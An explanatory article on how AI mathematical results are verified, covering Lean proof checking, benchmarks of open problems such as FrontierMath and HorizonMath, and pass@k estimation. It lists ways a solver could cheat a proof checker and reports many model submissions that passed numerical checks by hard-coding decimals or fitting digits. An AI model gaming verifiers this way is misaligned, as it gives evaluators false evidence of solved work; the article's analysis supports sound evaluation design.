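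A witness verifier could not have accepted Astra's solution to problem 74. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some infinite graphs need infinitely many colours even though they are nearly bipartite, meaning that any *n* of their points can be made bipartite by removing at most *f*(*n*) lines. They thought such graphs exist however slowly *f* grows. Astra proved that if *f* grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. Adamczewski and Bloom call this a disproof by counterexample. The counterexample is the function *f*, and showing that it works requires a proof about every possible graph.

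Even a claim that something exists can need a proof instead of an example. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, asks about sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The powers of 2 from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in a run that cost $405, too much to count towards its score. It showed that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ for suitable *n*. In its current form, the proof doesn't establish how large *n* has to be, so it doesn't provide a specific set for a verifier to check.

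Formal statements also prevent solvers from succeeding by guessing when a question has few possible answers. Mathematicians know that it takes 5, 6 or 7 colours to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. If the question asked for the exact number, a guess would be right about one time in three. FrontierMath Erdős instead uses three conjectures, one for each number, and a solver has to prove or disprove each.

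The drawback is that the solver has to formalise the argument as well as find it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, was 18 pages long. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because the solution relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain. A failed attempt may therefore reflect a missing library or a small budget. Epoch AI says its collection of open problems uses custom verifiers instead, partly to separate mathematical ability from skill at formalising.

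### What the tester still has to trust

FrontierMath Erdős accepts a proof only if it passes Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator takes the solver's file and the tester's own copy of the statement. Its designers assumed that the solver might try to cheat.

| Way to cheat | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Prove an easier theorem that looks like the conjecture | The theorem must be identical to the tester's copy |
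| Redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition behind the statement must be identical too |
| Assume the conjecture, or leave a gap in the proof | Only Lean's three standard axioms are allowed |
| Switch off proof checking | Comparator runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again |
| Tamper with Lean or its library | Only the solver's source file leaves the machine it worked on |

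Proof checkers with the same purpose can disagree. Adamczewski first graded OEIS Open with an older program called SafeVerify, then rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources, so the total fell from 147 to 144.

The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Lean accepted it because its kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own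 kernel missed.

Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Nanoda had an unrelated bug, already fixed in its current version, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. This is a reasonable defence of independent checkers, but it also means that a tester has to keep them current. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless somebody asked it to.

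Lean's developers have since added stronger checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler and other software used to run it could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Anyone who uses several of these checkers now has little reason to worry about a kernel bug.

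A more serious worry is that the formal statement may not match what its author meant, and no proof checker can detect that. Kevin Buzzard gives an example on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A careless Lean version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A solver would get full marks for this counterexample in a benchmark that accepts disproofs.

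Buzzard also looked at a large collection of papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed so. For one paper on a conjecture from 1960, the main theorem in the Lean code was only one of the paper's corollaries.

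Checking a statement is easiest when it uses few definitions and experts have already vetted them. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines to state in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. By contrast, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

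The risk of misstatement is moderate for the two benchmarks. In an earlier project, people reviewed the 44 OEIS conjectures that the project's own system had settled and found no misstatements, but nobody has checked the whole set. Adamczewski thinks that some are probably misstated and that those are easier to settle. That would inflate every model's score, though it probably wouldn't change their ranking much. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that an AI system had written, and in September 2026 Epoch AI was still looking for Lean experts to review them.

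### Letting "impossible" be a correct answer

A solver can give up and answer "impossible" without proving it. If it looks for an object and says "impossible" whenever it fails to find one, it will be right on every question that has no solution. Its guess rate on those questions is 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1, and a correct "impossible" without proof is no evidence that the solver did the work.

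A tester can avoid the problem by setting only questions that have solutions, but then a solver loses no marks for always claiming that an object exists, even if it would confidently describe one when there is none. The table compares four imaginary solvers on tests of 100 questions. One always says "impossible", and the other three find an object in 40% of the cases where one exists.

| Solver | All questions have solutions | Half have none, and the word "impossible" is enough | Half have none, and both answers need a certificate |
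|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "impossible" | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Says "impossible" when its search fails | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| Always claims a solution exists | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Proves 40% of the impossible cases, leaves the rest blank | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The first test can't distinguish between the last three solvers, and the second ranks the solver that gives up above the only one that can prove impossibility. Requiring a certificate for both answers fixes this.

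Requiring proof of either answer is easy when both have short certificates. To show whether a graph can be coloured with two colours, the solver can submit a colouring or a cycle of odd length. For a set of linear constraints, the solver can submit values that meet them or multipliers that show they conflict. For satisfiability, the solver can submit an assignment or a refutation, provided the instances are small enough to keep refutations manageable.

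If a certificate of impossibility would be too long, the tester can plant an answer. To make a graph that can be properly coloured with three colours, the tester secretly assigns each point one of the colours, then draws lines only between points of different colours. The tester then knows that "impossible" is wrong, and a verifier can accept any proper colouring. However, the colouring may be too easy to find. If there are too few lines, almost any sensible method will find one, and if the lines are very dense, they may make the groups of points that share a colour obvious.

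A tester can also plant a structure that makes a proper colouring with three colours impossible. Four points that are all joined to one another do this, but a solver that learned to look for them could answer every question without understanding anything else about the graph. A less obvious construction starts with two triangles that share a side. In any proper colouring with three colours, the two corners that aren't on the shared side must have the same colour. If two such pairs of triangles share one of these corners, A, then the opposite corners, B and C, must both have the same colour as A. Joining B to C therefore makes a proper colouring impossible.

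The resulting graph has 7 points and 11 lines, and no four of its points are all joined to one another. Removing the line between B and C makes it colourable again. A tester can hide either version inside a larger graph, and a solver that relies on general appearance will probably give the same answer for both. The tester still has to confirm that the larger graph containing the colourable version can itself be coloured. The three-sentence argument about A, B and C is also a complete certificate that the uncolourable version has no valid colouring, even though there are 3⁷, or 2,187, ways to assign colours to its points.

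For questions that no special-purpose certificate covers, the tester can ask for a formal proof of the statement or of its negation. A solver that only guesses which is true gets no credit. This works even when the tester doesn't know the answer, although Adamczewski and Bloom note that a few conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. For small finite questions, an ordinary verifier that accepts both kinds of certificate is usually better, because the solver doesn't have to learn Lean.

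## Building tests from unsolved problems

A verifier can check an answer that nobody has seen before, so a tester can build a benchmark from unsolved problems. A solver can't recall the solution to such a problem, look it up or get it from a leaked answer key, because nobody has found one. Guessing is also unlikely to work on a problem that experts have failed to solve for years.

A leaked verifier usually does less damage than a leaked answer. A program that checks whether a matrix is Hadamard doesn't show how to build such a matrix. A solver could use the program to test its attempts, but it could probably have written the same program itself.

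### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI released the first 14 problems of FrontierMath: Open Problems in early 2026 and expanded the collection to 50 in July. Working mathematicians propose problems from their own research that they would like to see solved. An editorial board of three mathematicians reviews the proposals, and Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers:

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
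|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | It settles a problem at least ten years old that at least two independent teams have worked on. |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce work of this standard regularly. |
| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it. |

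The contributors to the first set also estimated how hard the problems were for people. Depending on the problem, between two and a hundred mathematicians had made a serious attempt. The person best placed to solve each one would need between a week and ten years of full-time work for an even chance of success, though contributors warned that these time estimates might be noise.

A list of unsolved problems fixed in advance gives AI results what Epoch AI calls a "denominator". One solved problem is hard to interpret unless readers know how many similar problems the models failed to solve.

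One of the original problems is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M₂₃. A polynomial's Galois group consists of the rearrangements of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them with rational coefficients. For example, the roots of (*x*² − 2)(*x*² − 3) are √2, −√2, √3 and −√3, and only 4 of their 24 rearrangements are in the group. A rearrangement in the group can swap √2 with −√2 but can't replace √2 with √3, because their squares are different.

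A typical polynomial of degree 23 has no such restrictions, so its group contains all 2.6 × 10²² rearrangements of its roots, while M₂₃ contains only 10,200,960. M₂₃ is one of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to none of the infinite families of simple groups, and it was the only one for which nobody had found a suitable polynomial. A computer can quickly check a candidate, but even large, highly optimised searches had no realistic chance of finding one. Before anyone solved the problem, Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* put the chance that a suitable polynomial exists with coefficients of fewer than 100 digits at 95–99%.

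Other tasks require a method that works at every size. One is to build a graph with 4*n* − 2 points for any given *n*. Any two joined points may share at most *n* − 2 neighbours, and for any two unjoined points, at most *n* − 1 other points may be joined to neither. When *n* is 2, a solver can split the six points into two groups of three and join every point to all three in the other group.

Some problems ask for a solution at infinitely many sizes, and no verifier can test them all. For these problems, Epoch AI has the solver submit an algorithm and runs it at sizes that have no known solution and are too large to search. An algorithm that succeeds at those sizes very probably uses a general method, but its success doesn't prove that it works at every size.

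The designer of an open problem can't test the verifier on a correct answer, because nobody has one. Epoch AI therefore uses warm-ups, which are variants with known solutions. In the warm-up for M₂₃, the solver must find a polynomial of degree 22 whose group is M₂₂, and mathematicians already have examples of these. Warm-ups also test whether the solver understands the instructions. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve them, so misunderstanding the instructions probably didn't cause their failures on the first open problems.

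In July Epoch AI dropped two problems because their verifiers couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once. The launch announcement had used this problem as its example of a "breakthrough" problem.

### What has been solved

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), AI had solved three of the problems by the end of July. At least four more have fallen since, all with substantial help from AI, for a total of at least seven. These are five of the solved problems:

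| Problem | What the solvers produced | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial with Galois group M₂₃ | The polynomial | Human, at first |
| Hadamard matrix with 668 rows | The matrix | AI, provisionally |
| Elliptic curve of rank at least 30 | A curve and 30 points on it | Human + AI |
| Description of the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers | A list of generators and relations, and later a proof | AI |
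| Election with no fair committee | A proof that no such election exists | Human + AI |

The M₂₃ solution shows that a witness can be checked without relying on how it was found. In *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*, Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026) narrowed the search to seven geometric objects, any of which might have led to a polynomial with rational coefficients. They expected the seven to be linked in a way that would rule this out, but one was not linked to the others, and they have no conceptual explanation for this. They calculated its coefficients as decimals, without controlling the rounding errors, and used a program to identify the exact numbers that the decimals approximated. These steps proved nothing, but an algebra program could then certify the resulting polynomials. The simplest has coefficients of at most 11 digits.

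The Hadamard matrix with 668 rows needed even less explanation, because anybody can check it by confirming that each of its 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly 334 places. Levent Alpöge announced it on X in August, along with matrices for every other missing size up to 2,000. Like Frank Cole at the blackboard, he did not explain the result. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, reports that this "one-tweet mathematics" annoyed some colleagues.

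An elliptic curve is a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how many independent points with rational coordinates it has. The previous record rank was 29. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* requires a curve's five coefficients and the *x*-coordinates of 30 points. The verifier computes the *y*-coordinates and checks that the points are independent, which proves that the rank is at least 30. Proving that the rank is exactly 30 currently depends on unproved conjectures.

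For the 2-adic problem, passing the verifier did not prove that an answer was correct. The verifier can test only finite parts of the absolute Galois group, because the group is infinite and the required format specifies some exponents only by their remainders modulo 85,667,662,080. In June, the verifier accepted answers from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q₂* described these answers in early July as probably correct but unproved. It now marks the problem as solved and links to a full write-up.

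None of these five solutions came from Epoch AI's own test runs, in which a model gets four attempts at each problem and up to a million tokens of output per attempt. People often worked closely with the models, which made credit hard to assign. Huang and colleagues used three models to search the literature, write code and rule out approaches. One of the researchers said that nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. Epoch AI at first labelled such solutions human, then added the "human + AI" label in September.

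A problem's importance can also look different once somebody has solved it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the solution of a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and that Brian had rated moderately interesting. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. That decision may well be right, but it weakens the claim that the ratings were fixed in advance.

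### Matching the digits of an unknown formula

HorizonMath, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has 113 problems. Ten have known solutions and are for calibration, while the other 103 are open. Wang and colleagues publish their verifiers, while Epoch AI sells access to its own. Each solution must be an exact formula for a constant, an object that beats a published record, or an object of a kind nobody has found. An example of the last is a set of three 10 × 10 Latin squares where overlaying any two gives every ordered pair of digits exactly once.

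The verifier accepts an exact formula, or closed form, if its value matches the constant's known value to 20 digits, or to every known digit if fewer than 20 are known. If the digits of wrong formulas were random, one formula in 10²⁰ would match 20 digits by accident, and a solver who tried a billion formulas would have a 1 in 100 billion chance of a false match.

But digits aren't always random, and two different numbers can be close for a reason. The best-known example is e^(π√163), which differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth. The two agree to 29 significant digits, so a 20-digit comparison would wrongly accept the whole number as an exact formula. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a formula that passes as a high-confidence conjecture until somebody proves it.

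They show at most five significant figures of the constant in the prompt, which is enough to test an idea. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, derived the formula ln 3/(24π²) for one of the calibration problems, calculated 0.0046380 and found that it matched the value in the prompt. But five figures are too few for a solver to build a formula from the digits alone. The fraction 1006/567 agrees to eight significant figures with a constant that begins 1.77425042, but a 20-digit comparison would show that the two numbers differ.

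A solver can also get all 20 digits without doing the intended work of finding a formula. Many of the problems define the constant by an integral, which a standard program can calculate to a hundred digits. A language model therefore inspects each submission and rejects numerical integration, long sums that approximate infinite series, hard-coded decimals and coefficients that look fitted to the known digits.

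| Model | Calibration problems solved (of 10) | Open problems solved (of 103) | Passed the numerical check but broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Without the inspection, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have appeared to solve 60 problems instead of 10. A digit match therefore depends on the inspection for most of its value as evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the inspecting model can make mistakes. If it missed one in twenty of GPT-5.6 Sol's inadmissible answers, it would let through two or three false solutions, compared with four real ones, so people still need to check apparent discoveries.

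### The six new results

Experts verified all six of the new results. GPT-5.4 Pro found three, and GPT-5.6 Sol Max found the same three and three more. Four of the six are closed forms, including one for a constant that comes up in a calculation with spinors, which physicists use to describe particles such as electrons:

*I*₀ = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 + √*z*)/(1 + *z*)³ · (2*E*(*z*) − (1 − *z*)*K*(*z*)) d*z*

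*K* and *E* are the complete elliptic integrals, standard functions that give, among other things, the period of a pendulum and the circumference of an ellipse. The source of the integral gives no closed form for it. GPT-5.4 Pro returned

*I*₀ = Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The two terms are about 0.927037 and 0.847213, and their sum matches the integral to 140 digits.

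Wang and colleagues also outline a derivation, so this result no longer rests on digits alone. Substituting √*z* = (1 − *x*)/(1 + *x*) and using a known identity for *E* and *K* gives

*I*₀ = (8√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 − *x*²)/(1 + *x*²)³ · *E*(1 − *x*²) d*x*

Integration by parts replaces *E* with *K* and shows that *I*₀ is 2√2/π times the second derivative, at *k* = 1, of

*F*(*k*) = ∫₀¹ *k* *K*(1 − *x*²)/(*k*² + *x*²) d*x* = π/(2√(1 + *k*²)) · *K*(1/(1 + *k*²))

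Differentiating the right-hand side twice gives *I*₀ = 2*E*(1/2) − *K*(1/2)/2. Substituting the long-known expressions for *E*(1/2) and *K*(1/2) in terms of Γ gives GPT-5.4 Pro's formula.

The other closed forms are for the fifth moment of the Airy function, a standard function in optics and quantum mechanics, and for two quantities in the theory of electromagnetic waves.

The remaining two results improve published records. In one problem, the solver slides 128 thin triangles of fixed slopes up and down to minimise the area they cover together. GPT-5.4 Pro reduced the area from 0.1148 to 0.1091. Its answer was a program that searches numerically for good positions, although Wang and colleagues intended to exclude problems that standard numerical optimisation could solve.

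The other record concerns the diagonal Ramsey number *R*(*k*, *k*), the smallest number of points such that, however the lines between them are coloured red or blue, some *k* of the points are joined entirely in one colour. For large *k*, this number is at most roughly *c*ᵏ, and the best published value of *c* was 3.7992. GPT-5.4 Pro lowered *c* to 3.6961. No single colouring could prove this bound, but a theorem published in 2024 shows that it holds if certain functions satisfy a set of inequalities. The model submitted the functions, and the verifier checked the inequalities over the whole range.

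### What acceptance establishes

| What the solver submits | What acceptance establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A closed form | The formula and the constant agree to as many as 20 digits. | Whether they are equal |
| An object that beats a record | The object is valid and better than the old record. | Whether something better exists |
| An object of a kind nobody had found | Such an object exists. | How many others there are, and whether there is a general method for building them |

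The last two rows assume that the verifier is correct, and the first also assumes that the inspecting model was right to allow the formula. A valid record can still be a minor achievement if few people had tried to beat the old one. Epoch AI includes a record only if people have tried hard to break it, and retires the problem after the first improvement. The elliptic curve record rose from 30 to 31 within three days, and nobody can yet tell how hard 32 will be.

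Some problems need human judgement even when the verifier's calculations are exact. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents 29 open problems, many of which ask for a rule that explains the coefficients of a family of polynomials. In one already solved example, the polynomial 1 + 2*q* + *q*² + *q*³ describes the five staircase paths across a 3 × 3 grid that stay on or above the diagonal. The rule must give one path the value 0, two the value 1, one the value 2 and one the value 3. The area between the path and the diagonal is such a rule, and it works at every grid size.

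A solver could also list the five paths and assign them the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 in any order. The total would be right, but the rule would explain nothing. Cainelli and colleagues couldn't find a formal test that separates natural rules from arbitrary ones. A language model therefore judges whether each rule that passes the verifier is natural, and a mathematician has to review those it approves.

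### The price of using open problems

A benchmark with verifiers can include only problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's collection leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and its problems ask for concrete objects or algorithms. Much of mathematics consists of developing concepts and general theories, which no such verifier could grade. AI may be unusually good at finding checkable objects, and if so, progress on these problems would exaggerate its progress elsewhere. Benchmarks of open conjectures that accept formal proofs, such as the one by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoid part of this bias.

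An open problem also becomes less useful as a test once someone publishes a solution, because models in Epoch AI's tests can search the web and could copy it. Epoch AI therefore retires solved problems. It doesn't report percentage scores, since two models tested at different times would face different sets. People can solve the problems too. A human solution to one problem appeared after Epoch AI had accepted it. While Cainelli and colleagues were still preparing their paper, researchers, including one of the benchmark's authors, published solutions to two of its problems.

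HorizonMath reports percentages. Its paper also gives the formula for *I*₀ and the positions of all 128 triangles, which later models may have seen in training. A tester who reuses the benchmark should move the solved formulas to the calibration set and replace the old records with the new ones.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes because an unsolved problem, unlike an ordinary test question, may have no answer. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that at least 10% of its open problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept. In some cases the object doesn't exist, and in others it may be too large to check. Epoch AI leaves out problems that most mathematicians believe have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, but keeps those on which opinion is divided.

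The election problem turned out to be impossible. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* defines a committee as unfair if some group of voters could do better with its proportional share of the seats. Suppose there are two seats, three voters approve candidates 1 and 2, and five voters approve candidates 3 and 4. The committee of 1 and 2 is unfair because the five voters, who are more than half the electorate, could use their one seat to elect candidate 3. The committee of 3 and 4 is fair because three of eight voters are too few to claim a seat.

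The task was to find an election in which every possible committee is unfair. Three researchers working with GPT-6 Astra proved that no such election exists. The verifier can only test elections, so it could never have accepted this proof, but Epoch AI marked the problem as solved. Before the proof, each failed attempt had looked like a shortcoming of the model.

This ambiguity grows as models improve. Suppose a quarter of the problems have no solution. If a model solves 10% of the solvable problems, about 27% of its failures are on impossible ones. If it solves 80% of them, that share rises to about 63%.

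A model may also fail because it stops too soon. Epoch AI found that early models sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it. On HorizonMath, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an average of 102,000 tokens when it failed a calibration problem, but 74,000 when it failed one of the hardest open problems. A longer run or a more encouraging prompt might have produced a different result.

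## Repeated attempts and pass@k

The guess rates so far are for a single attempt. People who test AI models often let a model attempt the same question many times and count the question as solved if any attempt is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that is correct 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and, if its attempts are independent, a pass@20 of 88%.

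### Estimating pass@k

A tester could make exactly k attempts at each question and see whether any succeeded, but this gives a noisy estimate. The usual method is to make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced this estimator for programming tests, and mathematics benchmarks now use it too.

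Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This counting method is right on average. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ gives 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The tester then averages the counting estimates over all the questions.

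The n attempts have to be independent attempts at the whole task. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe software that instead sets n to the number of unit tests run on a single program. A program that passes four of its ten tests has failed the task, but this mistake gives it a pass@5 of 98%. (Their evidence is mostly synthetic, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.)

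The formula also can't estimate pass@k for k larger than n. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives the example of a model that solves one problem once in 1,000 tries and another once in 100,000. With 256 attempts at each, the model will usually solve neither. But with 4,096 attempts at each, it has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second.

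### How guessing grows with k

The calculation behind the Kimi Team's eight-guess filter works for any number of guesses. If each guess has a chance g of being right, the chance that at least one of k independent guesses is right is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ.

| What the solver guesses | 1 try | 8 tries | 32 tries | 128 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option in four | 25% | 90% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
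| An exact value with g = 5% | 5% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| A random three-colouring of the Petersen graph | 0.2% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% | 88% |
| An exact value with g = 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 12% | 64% |
| A witness with g = one in a million | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A solver that never repeats a guess does better than the table shows, and will always find the right option among four within four tries.

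Published evaluations use values of k like these. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) uses k = 128 for AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. At that k, random guessing would get about 12% of the questions right. The paper uses k = 16 for MATH, where 16 independent guesses per question would get more than half of the small-integer answers right.

To limit the effect of guessing, k × g should be at most a tenth of the score. Guessing can't add more than k × g to pass@k, so under this rule at least nine in ten of the solved questions were solved some other way. If a model scores 50% and g is 1/1000, k can be as high as 50. If it scores 5%, the limit is 5. On four-option questions, g is 1/4, so a score of 50% breaks the rule even at k = 1.

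Under the rule, a large k also requires a lot of testing. Using k = 1,024 for a score of 50% is justified only if the guess rate is below about 1 in 20,000, and establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 guesses, all of them wrong.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, since a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by accident. That range is sensible for many exact-value tests, but any fixed range allows too many attempts at multiple-choice questions and unnecessarily limits attempts at problems whose witnesses are very hard to guess.

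In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia-160M, a tiny model, 10,000 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. Its score rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, where a program has to pass hidden tests, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect the models had seen too little code in training. The answer format probably matters too, because a model is much more likely to produce the right small integer by chance than a working program.

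But a rare success can come from sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues also read 105 solutions in which a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had reached the correct answer to a grade-school problem. More than 90% of the solutions were sound. On the questions the model got right at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 solutions were sound and one was flawed. The other three came from a question with a wrong reference answer.

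### Finding the correct attempt

Repeated attempts are useful in practice only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. Suppose a person needs a proper three-colouring of the Petersen graph and has a program that checks colourings. If they try 1,000 random colourings, there is an 87% chance that the program accepts at least one, and an accepted colouring is as good as one found by careful reasoning. If they instead need the number of proper three-colourings, a list of 1,000 guesses that includes the right number is useless, because they can't tell which guess is right.

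Pass@k measures what a model and a verifier can achieve together, but if there is no verifier, the model could reach that score only if someone who already knew the answer picked out the correct attempt.

Brown and colleagues measured the difference on MATH. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. They also tried choosing a final answer without the reference answers, by taking the most common answer, using a reward model (a model trained to score responses), or combining the two. Over the same increase in attempts, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

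Majority voting fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 20%, its pass@100 is above 99.99%, but adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

When tests can check answers automatically, more attempts can solve more tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. But the benchmark's hidden tests identified the correct attempts, and a developer with an unfixed bug may not have such tests.

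The comparison should also include the cost of the attempts. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues with five attempts per issue, for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt per issue, for $51.

### Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning?

A dispute about how models learn to reason depends on what pass@k measures. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many questions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model before this training is called the base model. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) explains that researchers often use pass@k to measure a model's potential because training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one.

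*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had also left them unable to produce some of those solutions.

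Lucky answers could produce the same pattern, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model did so for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Results on programming problems, where guessing is much harder, followed the same pattern. This is good evidence that base models can solve some problems they rarely get right, but the AIME check covers very few problems.

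In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues replied that pass@k gives base models credit for correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. It uses the same estimator, with c replaced by the number of attempts that meet both conditions. If only one of the two correct answers in the earlier ten-attempt example has sound reasoning, pass@3 is still 53% but CoT-Pass@3 is 30%.

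Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had a smaller model judge each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks there was little difference, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems with integer answers didn't carry over to Minerva's physics questions.

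At k = 1,024, a blind guesser would get 64% of AIME answers right, so Wen and colleagues were right to distrust final answers at that k. Their own measure depends on how accurately the judge assesses reasoning. Wrongly accepting flawed reasoning would tend to help the base model, which produced more of it, so such mistakes probably don't explain the gap. But the judge may also have rejected sound reasoning because the base model explained it badly. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judgments by hand, and they acknowledge that the judge is fallible and that they tested few models.

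### Later tests of the dispute

Yang compared nine public trained models with their base models, under the usual limits on response length, to test whether the base models' lead at large k was statistically significant. A trained model was reliably ahead at small k and behind at large k in only one narrow case, which was no longer significant after a correction for testing many models.

The length limit alone could change the result. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), one base model was cut off on 31% of its attempts, and its trained version on 12%. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossover at that limit. There was an unconvincing one at 16,000 tokens and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

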